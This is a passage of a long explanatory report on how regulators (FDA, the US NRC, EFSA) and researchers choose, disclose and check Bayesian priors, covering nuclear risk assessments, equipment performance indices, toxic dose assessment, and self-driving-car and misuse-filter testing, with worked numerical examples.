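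Doctors and patients see a shorter version of the result. Microbiome Times' *FDA Approves First Fecal Microbiota Product* reports success rates of 70.6% and 57.5%, their source in a statistical analysis of both studies, and the number of patients from each. This discloses the borrowing but not its effect, since readers would also need the phase 3 trial's rates of 71.2% and 62.4% to see that borrowing increased the estimated benefit by about half.

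Outsiders can't rerun the company's model from the paper alone. The patient data were not public when the paper was published, though the authors might supply them on request, and code availability is listed as "Not applicable". Under the 2026 draft, FDA would expect to receive the code, but the draft does not call for publishing it.

### Who chooses the alternatives

The main weakness of a sensitivity analysis is that the applicant decides which alternative priors are "reasonable", the word FDA uses in the draft. Before the test, the filter's developer could commit to a table that gives the old attempts 100%, 75% and 50% weight, and then truthfully report that the claim passed under every prior it tried. The tipping point, at a weight of 49.9%, would be just outside the table.

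Fixing the alternative priors in advance stops the developer from dropping a row after seeing an unwelcome result, but it doesn't help if the range was too narrow from the start. In that case, the reviewer has to object to the plan or run the analysis with other priors itself. FDA reviewers sometimes intervene, as when they asked for the revised Rebyota analysis, but they can only act on what they know. A reviewer who didn't know about the contractor's five breaches could not add the row in which the claim about the filter falls to 55%.

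Conflict checks give an applicant another way to drop inconvenient priors from a sensitivity analysis. In Penn's invented cancer trial, 18 of 40 patients respond, and the software reports no conflict with the experts' pooled prior but mild conflict with a sceptical one. Some conflict is expected, because a sceptical prior is supposed to disagree with favourable early results, but an applicant might cite it as a reason to discard that prior. Penn's example also centres the sceptical prior on a response rate of 20%, although the trial's null hypothesis is 30%, which makes the prior look less credible than it should.

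Some conclusions hold across very different priors even when there is little data. Sokolova and colleagues report this for the strong conclusion of a 12-patient trial of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Their finding applies only to the priors they examined.

A tipping-point analysis makes the choice of rows less important, though the applicant still chooses the family of priors. Some methods calculate the worst result over a whole class of priors. A simpler step would be to let the reviewer add rows to the planned table before the test begins. FDA already wants to discuss the prior with applicants at that stage, and each extra row would usually require only another run of the same code.

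## Nuclear risk assessments and plant-specific data

A drug company that borrows old data has to tell FDA why it needs them, whereas US nuclear operators have to justify not updating a prior. Guidelines for data analysts from EPRI (2013), the electricity industry's research institute, describe a plant whose analysts skipped the Bayesian calculation for equipment that had never failed there. Expert reviewers called this unacceptable.

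These failure rates go into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA starts with events that disturb a reactor, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power. It then identifies the combinations of pump, valve and human failures that could turn each event into an accident, and adds up the frequencies of these combinations. One important result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's fuel. A PRA needs failure rate estimates for many components, most of which rarely fail.

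### Why the industry supplies the prior

A single plant's record often provides little information about the failure rate of a reliable component. One of EPRI's examples is the rupture of an aftercooler, a heat exchanger that cools compressed air. The record covers 87,451 hours, about ten years, without a rupture. Dividing failures by hours gives an implausible rate of zero. Jeffreys' prior gives 0.5/87,451, or 5.7 ruptures per million hours, but that figure mostly reflects how short the record is. EPRI warns that such an estimate can be several orders of magnitude too high for reliable equipment.

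Analysts start from a generic prior, a distribution built from many plants, and update it with their own plant's record. In 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a widely used set of these priors, *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (NUREG/CR-6928), based mostly on data from 1998 to 2002. The third update, by Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), extends the data through 2020. Performance has generally improved since the 1980s and early 1990s, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, so an old prior could make a plant look worse than it is.

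Nuclear analysts can estimate how much failure rates vary between plants because the United States has roughly a hundred reactors. If plants differ a lot, the generic prior is wide and carries little weight, even when it summarises many operating hours. The misuse filter, by contrast, had only one earlier version, and the developer's prior treated the old and new filters as if they had the same breach rate.

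A published prior also leaves an analyst less room to choose a favourable source, but the analyst still has to decide which generic category a component belongs to and whether the industry and plant data cover the same parts. If the industry's pump data include the circuit breaker and the plant's data do not, the two rates cover different sets of parts. EPRI tells analysts to compare these component boundaries before combining the data.

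### Three components, updated

EPRI's guidelines contain three worked comparisons using the gamma-Poisson rule for failures over time. The prior for a relief valve that opens when it should stay shut is Gamma(0.35, 2,896,627). The plant recorded five failures in 913,133 hours, so the posterior is Gamma(5.35, 3,809,760). Dividing the first parameter by the second gives a mean of about 1.4 failures per million hours.

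The table gives all three components, with rates per million hours. The last column is the probability, under the prior, of a record at least as far from expectation as the plant's.

| Failure | Prior mean | Plant's own rate | Posterior mean | Prior's share of total hours | Probability of such a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aftercooler ruptures | 1.19 | 0 (none in 87,451 hours) | 1.12 | 94% | 90% |
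| Relief valve opens | 0.12 | 5.5 (5 in 913,133 hours) | 1.40 | 76% | 0.01% |
| Motor-driven pump stops running | 19.7 | 76.7 (35 in 456,567 hours) | 74.5 | 4% | 6% |

The aftercooler's prior is equivalent to about 16 times as many hours of data as the plant's own record contains. This would be far too much under FDA's 2010 marker for excessive borrowing, but EPRI considers it normal. The prior and the record agree, and ten years without a failure lower the estimate by only 6%.

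The pump's prior, by contrast, comes from a non-nuclear application with few running hours and has almost no effect on the result. Jeffreys' prior would have given nearly the same posterior.

The relief valve's posterior mean is about 12 times the industry's rate and a quarter of the plant's, and it may describe neither. If the plant's valves work under harsher conditions than most, their true rate is probably close to 5.5, and the update makes them look about four times more reliable than their record. EPRI says the analyst must investigate whether the two sources describe the same population. If they don't, it may be better to choose one estimate than to combine the two.

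A single effective sample size would also describe this prior poorly. It supplies 76% of the hours but only 0.35 of the 5.35 failures. Before the plant had any record, one early failure would have nearly quadrupled the estimated rate, but halving the rate would have taken 2.9 million hours without a failure, or about 330 years for one valve. A reviewer needs both of the prior's parameters to see that a failure changes the estimate much more easily than failure-free operation does, and an applicant can report them in one line.

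### From the regulation to the data requirement

No US nuclear regulation specifies how operators should choose a prior. Their duty comes from several documents, only some of which are binding.

The highest-level requirement is a binding rule, section 50.71(h) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to companies with a combined licence for construction and operation. NRC's *RG 1.200, Rev. 3* explains that the company must develop a PRA, then maintain and upgrade it. The PRA must cover the initiating events and operating modes for which NRC-endorsed standards exist one year before the scheduled fuel loading. Most operating US reactors have older licences, to which this duty does not apply.

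Operators of the older reactors usually submit PRA results when they request something, such as a change to their licence. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers these requests, NRC says that operators should identify how their methods, data and criteria for considering risk are appropriate for the decision. Operators can also use a PRA to sort equipment by safety significance under section 50.69, which requires peer review of the PRA against a standard or criteria that NRC has endorsed.

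Regulatory Guide 1.200 explains how an operator can show that a PRA is good enough for such uses. The guidance endorses, with some exceptions, a standard written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The detailed requirements on priors are in that standard.

The standard sets three levels of rigour, called capability categories. NRC expects Category II, current good practice, to be adequate for most applications. Four of the data requirements that EPRI discusses bear on priors:

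- IE-C4 requires the analyst to justify the choice of prior for the frequency of an initiating event. It applies at every level of rigour.
- DA-D1 covers component failures and calls for a Bayesian update, or an equivalent method, when the analyst combines generic and plant data. It also permits noninformative priors.
- DA-D4 requires a check that the posterior is reasonable.
- IE-D3 concerns the documentation of uncertainty in initiating events, where peer reviewers have looked for the basis of the chosen distribution.

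DA-D4 comes closest to a requirement to disclose the prior's influence. According to EPRI, an analyst at Category II must consider the "relative weight of evidence provided by the prior and the plant-specific data". DA-D4 sets no limit on the prior's weight and does not require analysts to report an effective sample size. An analyst could meet it for the aftercooler by explaining why a prior with 16 times the weight of the plant's record is appropriate.

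These requirement numbers come from the edition that EPRI used in 2013. Later editions may number or word the requirements differently, so an application should name the edition as well as the requirement.

### Checking that the posterior is reasonable

EPRI lists several checks to accompany DA-D4. The analyst should plot the posterior and investigate any unusual shape, check that its mean makes sense given the inputs, and look for inconsistencies between the prior and the plant's data. If even large amounts of data hardly change the posterior, the prior may be too narrow. If a noninformative prior is combined with sparse data, the result may be too pessimistic.

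The main statistical test for inconsistency between the prior and the data comes from NRC's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823, 2003). A probability below 5% counts as strong evidence of inconsistency. FDA recommends the same kind of check for prior-data conflict.

The relief valve fails this 5% test, at 0.01%. The pump passes at about 6%, although its record is about four times worse than the prior's mean, because the prior is so wide. EPRI still questions the pump update after comparing the plotted distributions, which barely overlap, a warning sign that an analyst using only the 5% test would have missed. It suggests looking for early failures of new equipment or an unusual operating environment.

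EPRI gives another example in which one plant system has six failures in 2,000 hours, while six similar systems have a combined four failures in 9,650 hours. It reports that the six failures have a probability of 6.5% under the generic prior, Gamma(1.5, 1,160). Updating that prior with data from the other six systems lowers the probability to 0.17%. The system therefore looks like an outlier compared with the rest of the plant but not with the industry.

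Both figures are too low. EPRI calculated them with an Excel function that drops the fractional part of its inputs, so it treated 1.5 as 1. The exact probabilities are about 13% and 0.24%. The conclusions still hold, but the first result was much further from the 5% threshold than it looked. The function also rejects inputs below 1, so EPRI could not use it to test the relief valve's prior. A reviewer who received only the verdict "consistent" could not have found the error.

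Software can also change a prior's weight without changing its mean. NUREG/CR-6928 lists each distribution's parameters, mean, and error factor (the ratio of its 95th percentile to its median). Some analysts enter only the mean and error factor, tell the program that the distribution is lognormal, and let it convert the result to a gamma distribution for the update. EPRI warns that the new prior can be much weaker than the original.

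For a gamma prior whose first parameter is 0.5, the conversion reduces that parameter to about 0.23 and cuts the prior's equivalent hours by more than half. If the plant then runs without a failure for as many hours as the original prior represents, the original prior gives an estimate of half the generic rate. The converted prior gives less than a third, so the plant looks more reliable because of the file format. EPRI recommends keeping the original distribution.

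O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* reports that Ma and colleagues also tell users to check that the prior is consistent with the plant's data before updating. The publisher of a prior cannot make this check because it does not know which plant will use the prior.

### Dropping old failures

An analyst who finds an inconsistency may decide to leave some data out. EPRI allows this but advises caution when data are sparse, because removing even a few failures can have a large effect. If the plant's analysts dropped two of the relief valve's five failures, the posterior mean of its failure rate would fall from 1.40 to 0.88 per million hours.

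They might have a good reason, such as a repair that removed the cause. But EPRI notes that "it is easy to find justifications in hindsight, after seeing the data". It gives an example from an earlier NRC study of steam generator tube ruptures, in which a tube carrying hot reactor water breaks. Five ruptures occurred before 1987, three from 1987 to 1993 and none from 1994 to 1997. These numbers were too small to establish a trend, even though engineers could point to better inspections and water chemistry to explain the apparent improvement. According to the study, the trend would become statistically significant only in 2001, if no more ruptures occurred by then.

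The opposite mistake is to count the same data twice. A generic prior may already include data from the plant whose record is then used to update it, which can make the posterior too narrow. EPRI considers the effect negligible in most cases, because one plant contributes little to an industry average, but it makes an exception when the generic data are sparse or come mainly from the plant in question.

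### What peer review adds

NRC staff do not normally check every failure rate in a PRA. Teams of outside experts first compare the PRA with the standard, requirement by requirement, and record where it falls short. Two groups of reactor owners, one for each main US reactor type, sponsored the peer review process that EPRI describes. According to NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, peer review lets NRC staff focus on the PRA's key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns, and do less in-depth review of the whole model.

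The findings EPRI collected suggest that reviewers do look at priors. In one PRA, a single failure had moved the posterior mean outside the prior's uncertainty range, and nobody had documented whether the prior and the plant's data were consistent. The reviewers decided that the PRA did not meet Category II. In another, analysts had converted their distributions to lognormal form for no technical reason except to make the update easier.

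EPRI also reports a case in which the operator defended its decision not to update when there were no failures, using an example to argue that updating would make little difference. The reviewers found the example misleading because it used very small failure probabilities. For some distributions in NUREG/CR-6928, 200 to 1,000 demands without a failure could halve the mean.

This gives the owners of nuclear plants considerable influence over the review of one another's work. They all benefit if regulators trust PRAs, which is a reason to be strict, but they also benefit if reviews don't delay applications. EPRI's list shows that reviewers object to weak documentation, but it includes only the problems they noticed, so it doesn't show how often they miss a bad prior.

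### Whether an assumption changes the decision

A regulator may not need to spend much time on a doubtful prior for an unimportant valve. NRC's guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, therefore connects uncertainties to the decision that the PRA supports. The first edition, published in 2009, separates uncertainty about parameter values from uncertainty about the model and about what the PRA leaves out. The revised edition is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017).

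An assumption is "key" when a reasonable alternative could change the decision. The analyst identifies these assumptions, repeats the calculation with the alternatives and compares the results with the regulator's acceptance guidelines. If the decision changes, the operator has to justify its assumption or deal with the risk another way, for example by monitoring the equipment more closely.

Invented figures for the relief valve illustrate this. Suppose an operator wants to relax maintenance of a cooling system, which would add 5 in 100,000 to the probability that an unwanted valve opening leads to core damage. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, an increase in core damage frequency below 1 in a million per year counts as very small. For a larger increase, the operator also has to show that the plant's total core damage frequency is low enough.

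| Basis for the valve's failure rate | Openings per year | Increase in core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Industry prior alone | 0.0011 | 0.05 in a million |
| Industry prior updated with the plant's record | 0.012 | 0.6 in a million |
| Plant's record with Jeffreys' prior | 0.053 | 2.6 in a million |

The choice of prior moves the application from one region of the guidelines to another. The change occurs when the industry prior is given about 47% of its full weight. An operator that reported only the middle row would have followed the usual method but concealed the assumption that most affected the result.

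NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 defines a reasonable alternative as one that the technical community broadly accepts and that has at least as sound a basis as the assumption it challenges. This definition is more precise than FDA's "reasonable", and it prevents a hostile reviewer from inventing an extreme prior. But it also protects the operator's choice of prior, because a reviewer who has good reason to suspect a plant's valves, but no accepted model to replace the industry prior, might struggle to have that suspicion tested.

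Uncertainty about a parameter can also raise the estimated risk directly. Suppose an accident requires two identical valves to fail, and the PRA uses the same uncertain failure rate for both. If the true rate is higher than expected, it is higher for both valves, so the calculation has to use the average of the squared rate. For a gamma distribution with shape parameter α, this is (1 + 1/α) times the square of the average rate.

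That factor is about 3.9 for the relief valve's prior and about 1.2 after the plant's five failures. An analyst who squared the prior mean would therefore understate this part of the risk almost fourfold. Risk analysts call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation, and NUREG-1855 tells them to account for it. This is another reason to disclose a prior's full distribution, since neither its mean nor its equivalent hours would reveal the problem.

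### Priors made from judgement

Industry data cannot settle every frequency. Very large pipe breaks and rare earthquakes have too few precedents, so regulators and operators turn to experts.

NRC's main rules for earthquakes come from a procedure that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) set out in the 1990s and NRC updated in 2018 as NUREG-2213. A SSHAC study has to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations, so the result must show how far informed specialists could disagree. Studies have four levels, and the higher levels involve more experts, formal workshops and more documentation.

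The procedure gives participants separate roles. Resource experts supply data, and proponents argue for particular models. Evaluators weigh the models impartially and build the final distribution. At the higher levels, a peer review panel follows the study from the planning stage, so it can object to the choice of experts or data before there is a result. PRA reviewers, by contrast, usually see a prior only after the analysts have used it.

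FDA suggests formal elicitation in some cases but has no comparable procedure for it. A full SSHAC study would be excessive for one discount factor, but it would take little effort to separate the people who argue for a source from those who decide its weight. The filter's developer could ask its own engineers to argue for using the old attempts and have outsiders set the discount.

The pipe-break frequencies in NUREG-1829, which the NRC published in 2008, also came from expert judgement. A panel of specialists estimated how often breaks of different sizes would cause a reactor to lose cooling water. The project team combined their estimates using a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n estimates) and found that the results were sensitive to this choice.

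Suppose, for example, that three experts estimate the yearly frequency of a break at 1 in 100 million, 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. The geometric mean is about 2 in 10 million. The ordinary average is 3.4 in a million, about 16 times higher, because the most pessimistic estimate dominates it. The geometric mean limits the influence of that estimate. But the ordinary average is the frequency to expect if each expert is equally likely to be right, so it is usually more relevant for estimating an expected accident frequency.

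Neither method summarizes the panel neutrally. An applicant that uses elicited priors should report each expert's distribution, the method of combination and the result under at least one other method. Naming the experts is less important, and they may speak more freely if the report does not link them to their answers.

### New reactors and spacecraft

Priors matter more for reactor designs that have never operated. Reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal have little relevant operating history, and the US industry averages come from water-cooled plants. A molten salt pump may have little in common with the pumps in the generic data. The developer has to give the generic prior less weight, use results from test rigs or ask experts, and will have no plant data to correct a mistake until the reactor runs.

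The NRC has been writing rules for these designs. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) reports that in December 2024 the agency was still creating Part 53, a framework meant to cover any reactor technology and make more use of risk information. A central question was how the NRC could meet its legal standard of "reasonable assurance" effectively and efficiently. If the agency relies more on calculated risk to decide whether it has that assurance, priors can have more influence on the decision.

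NRC has a separate trial guide, Regulatory Guide 1.247, for PRAs of reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. It endorses a PRA standard for these reactors, with exceptions, along with industry guidance on peer review. In August 2026 NRC issued the first revision, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), also for trial use. The revision describes one acceptable approach, and the trial period allows NRC to change its position after developers have used it. Developers should use that time to agree with NRC on what counts as adequate support for a prior that has no operating record to draw on.

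NASA has a similar problem, because it flies many systems only a few times. Its guide *Bayesian Inference for NASA Probabilistic Risk and Reliability Analysis* (2009) shows analysts how to build priors from limited or uncertain data and how to compute posteriors by simulation when no simple formula exists. It emphasizes model checking, in which the analyst simulates data from the fitted model and checks whether the real data look unusual by comparison. This can reveal that a failure rate changes over time or differs between supposedly identical parts, which a table of alternative priors might miss. The guide does not set a disclosure rule for applicants.

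### How the nuclear approach differs from FDA's

The two systems ask for many of the same checks but divide the work differently.

| Question | FDA's 2026 draft | US nuclear PRA |
|---|---|---|
| What needs special justification? | Borrowing from earlier data | Failing to update generic data with the plant's record |
| Where does the prior usually come from? | Sources that the applicant finds and selects | Published industry distributions |
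| How should the applicant describe its weight? | With a measure such as effective sample size | By considering its weight relative to plant data, with no set measure |
| What happens if prior and data conflict? | The applicant assesses and reports it | The analyst investigates before relying on the posterior |
| Who examines the calculation first? | FDA reviewers, using submitted data and code | Industry peer reviewers |
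| Which alternatives should the applicant test? | Other priors, planned in advance | Reasonable alternatives to assumptions that could change the decision |

FDA's approach suits a trial with one main question and a few important priors. A PRA has too many priors for a regulator to discuss each one in advance, so NRC relies on common sources and peer review and concentrates on the assumptions that affect decisions. This works only if someone notices which priors affect decisions. NRC asks for more detail in some specialised areas. For example, its guidance on submissions that calculate the probability of cracks and breaks in metal components includes sections on sensitivity analyses, and tables listing what applicants should submit.

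An effective sample size would be easy to add to the nuclear approach. For a gamma prior it is the second parameter, which is already in the file, and for a beta prior it is the sum of the two parameters. An operator could sort its components by their contribution to core damage frequency and, for the top twenty, list the prior's parameters, the plant's failures and hours, and the posterior, making the relief valve easy to spot.

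Outsiders can see only part of the calculation. The NRC publishes most licence applications and its own evaluations of them, except for proprietary or security-related material. The full PRA normally stays with the operator, where NRC staff can audit it. The industry-average priors are public, so for a component with a gamma prior, an outsider would need only the component's failure count and operating hours at the plant to reproduce the posterior.

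## Priors that the applicant does not choose

A regulator that distrusts applicants' priors can set the prior itself, publish a default, or accept a claim only if it holds under the least favourable prior that fits the applicant's stated beliefs. Each option limits the applicant's freedom to choose a convenient prior but does not eliminate it.

### A fixed prior for nuclear safety equipment

US nuclear operators justify the priors in their own PRAs, but they cannot choose the prior in the Mitigating Systems Performance Index. NRC uses this index to monitor emergency equipment at running plants, such as backup diesel generators. It estimates how much recent equipment failures and downtime have changed the plant's core damage frequency. If the increase exceeds 1 in a million per year, the indicator turns from green to white and the plant can expect extra inspection.

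NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, published in 2005 after a trial at 20 reactors, explains the choice of prior. The index uses only three years of data, which is too little on its own for components that rarely fail. NRC therefore uses a constrained noninformative prior, which takes its mean from the industry average and is otherwise as vague as possible.

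For failures over time, the derivation starts from Jeffreys' prior, Gamma(0.5, 0), which has no finite mean. Suppose the industry's mean failure rate is m. Among distributions with that mean, the one that adds the least information to Jeffreys' prior (the maximum entropy solution) multiplies its density by exp(−βλ). The result is a gamma distribution with mean 0.5/β, so β has to be 0.5/m:

Constrained noninformative prior = Gamma(0.5, 0.5/m)

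The shape parameter is always 0.5, so the prior is equivalent to observing half a failure in 0.5/m hours, where m is the prior's mean. For failures on demand, the corresponding prior when m is small is a beta distribution with a first parameter of about 0.5 and an effective sample size of about 0.5/m demands.

Despite its name, this "noninformative" prior can carry a lot of weight. NRC's industry mean for a motor-operated valve that fails to open or close is 7 in 10,000, which makes the prior worth about 714 demands. The valve groups in the trial had between 7 and 1,241 demands in three years. The prior would therefore supply 99% of the combined prior and observed demands at the low end of that range and 37% at the high end. The prior carries more weight when failures are rarer, and one with a mean of 1 in 100,000 is worth 50,000 demands.

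### False alarms and missed problems

NRC chose the constrained noninformative prior for its error rates. In *Risk-Based Performance Indicators*, Hamzehee, Youngblood and colleagues (2002) set out to detect declining performance without mistaking normal variation for a decline. According to NRC, they compared three estimates in invented scenarios. Dividing failures by demands gave too many false alarms, because the number of failures in a short period is mostly chance. A prior describing how long-term averages vary across the industry missed too many real declines, because it gave little probability to very poor performance. The constrained noninformative prior best balanced false alarms against missed declines.

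The NRC describes these results only in words, but an invented example can illustrate their size. Suppose a group of valves has 500 demands in three years, and an alarm sounds when their estimated failure probability is more than twice the industry mean of 7 in 10,000. The last column assumes that the valves' true failure probability has risen tenfold.

| Estimate | Failures needed for an alarm | False alarms at a normal plant | Real declines missed |
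|---|---|---|---|
| Failures divided by demands | 1 | 30% | 3% |
| Constrained noninformative prior | 2 | 5% | 13% |
| Narrow prior worth five failures | 6 | almost none | 86% |

NRC admits that its choice of prior still gives a significant rate of false indications in many practical cases. At Palo Verde 2, one feedwater pump failed to start, and the index rose by 3 in a million, three times the threshold. About 0.4 failures were normal for that system over three years. NRC therefore proposed a frontstop, which prevents a single failure from turning the indicator white, and a backstop, which turns it white after a set number of failures regardless of the index. San Onofre 2 came within one failure of its backstop. Its salt-water pumps had failed six times in two years, but the index stayed near its baseline because good availability offset the failures.

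The need for two overrides shows the drawback of a fixed prior. Dana Kelly of Idaho National Laboratory notes that the constrained prior has a relatively light tail, so it responds slowly to sparse data. It responds most slowly when a component is much worse than the industry average, which is the kind NRC most needs to find. A mixture of a "good performance" and a "degraded performance" distribution would respond better, and NRC calls early work on one promising. But people would have to agree on what counts as degraded and how common it is, whereas the constrained prior needs only a mean.

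### What the operator can still influence

An operator that can't choose the prior still reports the failures. The NRC tested how much mistakes in the data change the index. One missed failure could change it by up to 3.3 in a million under the proposed rules, while leaving out a valve would change it by no more than about 0.04 in a million.

The indicator's color also depends on how failures are classified. Salem 1 had four diesel generator failures in one quarter of 2002, three of them within an hour of a successful start. With the frontstop, the indicator stayed just below white, but NRC found that it would have turned white if one of those three failures had happened after the first hour. A regulator that fixes the prior should therefore use some of the effort it saves to check failure reports.

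The regulator must also justify its own choice of mean. Suppose it fixed a constrained noninformative prior for misuse filters. After the clean test, the developer's claim would pass at 98.6% if the industry mean were 1 in 4,000, but fail at 91.7% if it were 1 in 1,000. The result changes at a mean of about 1 in 1,840, so the regulator would need breach records from many filters before it could set the mean with any confidence.

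A standard prior can also serve as a benchmark when the industry proposes its own. A group of reactor owners built "weakly informed" priors for portable emergency equipment. Idaho National Laboratory reviewed them for the NRC. It reproduced the group's method, compared the results with two constrained noninformative distributions, and documented several issues with the group's work.

### A default prior for toxic doses

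The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) sets a default prior but lets assessors depart from it. EFSA assesses chemicals in food partly by their benchmark dose, the dose that produces a small, specified change in test animals. The lower end of the uncertainty interval around that dose can become the starting point for setting a safe intake. In 2022 EFSA recommended that assessors calculate the interval with Bayesian methods.

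EFSA's slides (2023) give uninformative priors as the default and informative priors as a "recommended option". This is a weaker restriction than NRC's, because an assessor who uses an informative prior is still following the advice. Sometimes the assessor can't avoid using outside information. For example, if a study has no unexposed group, the assessor may have to use a prior to state the expected outcome at zero exposure. EFSA says there are few practical examples of this and advises consulting a specialist.

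A vague default prior usually gives a cautious result here, because more uncertainty lowers the starting point for calculating a safe intake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a study estimates the benchmark dose at 10 mg per kg of body weight, with a standard error of a factor of two. With the default prior, the lower end of a 90% interval is 3.2 mg. An informative prior centred on the same dose, with the same spread as the study's estimate, raises the lower end to 4.5 mg. If the safe intake is a fixed fraction of the lower end, it also rises by 40%. A manufacturer that uses such a prior should give the default result next to its own.

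The default is also more complicated than a single published distribution. *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) describes default priors that adapt to the study's design and to biologically plausible limits. The framework averages over several dose-response models and places priors on both the models and their parameters. A reviewer who reads "default priors" in a report would need the software version and settings to know which distributions the assessor used.

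EFSA introduced a reporting template for benchmark dose analyses in 2017, before it recommended Bayesian methods. People who want to depart from the default prior have less help. *Compilation of NTP and published dose‐response data*, a study for EFSA that draws on records from the US National Toxicology Program, concludes that users need more guidance on informative priors. It also creates a repository of prior distributions, which assessors could use as nuclear analysts use published industry averages.

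Setting a default hasn't ended the argument about method. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, issued a divergent opinion on EFSA's 2022 guidance. RIVM was concerned that the new Bayesian tool and EFSA's former tool give different benchmark doses, according to minutes of a meeting between the two bodies (EFSA, 2024). Both are public bodies, so neither side of this dispute is selling the chemical.

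### The least favourable prior

Both arrangements still use one complete distribution, and few people hold beliefs that detailed. In *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions*, Picard and Vander Wiel argue that a single, precisely defined prior, especially an informative one, often misrepresents what the analyst knows.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the applicant states and defends only one limited belief. The analyst then finds the prior that fits this belief and is least favourable to the claim. Software reliability researchers including Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao developed the method, at first for systems such as nuclear reactor protection.

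Suppose the filter's developer claims that the breach probability is at most L. Before the test, the developer has confidence θ that the filter meets a stricter goal, a breach probability of at most g. For example, L might be 1 in 1,000, g 1 in 10,000 and θ 90%. The developer specifies nothing else about the prior.

The probability of n clean attempts at breach rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The worst prior follows in two steps:

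- A share θ of the prior has to lie at or below g. These rates support the claim, so the worst case puts them where a clean test is least probable, which is exactly at g. Their weight after the test is θ(1 − g)ⁿ.
- The remaining share, 1 − θ, lies above g. The worst case makes the claim false there but keeps a clean test as probable as possible, so it puts the whole share just above L. Its weight is (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ.

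Dividing the favourable weight by the total gives the lower bound:

P(p ≤ L after n clean attempts) ≥ θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

With n = 1,000, L = 0.001 and g = 0.0001, the two likelihoods are 0.905 and 0.368. The claim passes if θ is 0.9, which gives a posterior confidence of 95.7%, but fails if θ is 0.5, which gives 71.1%. To pass, the developer has to be at least 88.5% sure beforehand of a bound ten times stricter than the claim, whereas the Beta(1, b) priors required somebody to be 86% sure of the claim itself.

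Under Beta(1, 4000), the probability that the filter meets the stricter goal is 33%. If the developer could defend only that part of its prior, the bound after the clean test would be 55%. The gap between 55% and the original 99.3% shows how much of the original figure came from the shape of the developer's prior.

### Road tests of self-driving cars

The best-known published use of the method is on self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) took up a RAND Corporation study's question of how far such cars must drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US drivers had about 10.9 fatal events per billion miles in 2013. RAND's conventional calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least that safe.

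Zhao and colleagues assumed a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers and calculated the distance for two values of θ. The table adds an even-odds case and the same calculations for the filter.

| Belief that the system meets the stricter goal | Fatality-free miles needed | Clean attempts needed on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.9 | 69 million | 830 |
| θ = 0.5 | 273 million | 3,270 |
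| θ = 0.1 | 476 million | 5,710 |
| No stated belief (RAND for cars, flat prior for the filter) | 275 million | 2,994 |

A strong prior belief cuts the required driving to a quarter, or 69 million miles, even with the worst prior that fits that belief. With even odds, there is no saving. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads when the paper appeared, so 69 million was a realistic target. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adopts the method on the grounds that high prior confidence could make the necessary testing feasible.

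This belief can never support a limit below the goal g, however long the test, because the worst prior could then put all its weight on rates that make the claim false. That restriction is sensible, but an applicant might respond by stating an extremely ambitious goal. Setting the goal equal to the claimed limit is no better, because the two likelihoods then cancel and the bound is θ, so a clean test adds nothing. The applicant should fix and justify both g and θ before testing.

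### After a failure or a new version

Earlier versions of the method covered only tests without failures. Zhao and colleagues extended it to tests with failures, but the extended method must also assume a lowest possible failure rate. Without that assumption, the worst prior could put the favourable share at a failure rate of zero. A single failure would rule out that rate, and no later testing could then support the claim.

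They set this floor at one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles, to allow for causes such as a tyre bursting on a motorway. After one fatality, a limit of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles requires 3.9 billion miles under this method with θ = 0.9, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. Much of that difference comes from the floor, since raising it a thousandfold reduces the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles. An applicant whose system has failed should therefore report the result for several floors.

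New versions raise the same problem as the filter's old test record. Zhao and colleagues add a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If φ is 1, the new version needs no testing. It needs about 19 million miles if φ is 0.99 and about 170 million if φ is 0.8, which is more than the old version needed from scratch.

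This approach suits the misuse filter better than a discount factor because the developer must state φ, its confidence that the new filter is no worse than the old one. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the old filter met the goal of 1 in 10,000, and the calculation uses all 3,999 old attempts and the 1,000 new ones. The claim then passes only if φ is at least 93%. The Beta(1, 4000) prior did not require a value for φ because it assumed that both filters had the same breach rate.

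Oddly, a longer clean record for the old filter can weaken the case for the new one. With φ at 95%, the claim passes at 96.4% when the old filter has survived 3,999 attempts, but the bound would fall to 43% if it had survived 40,000. A very long clean record is evidence that the old filter was almost perfect, and the worst prior allows an almost perfect old filter only where the new one is bad. Zhao and colleagues describe a stage like this as "too good to be true". A reviewer who sees good evidence lower the bound should ask the developer for a more detailed belief about how the versions are related, since the single number φ produces the effect.

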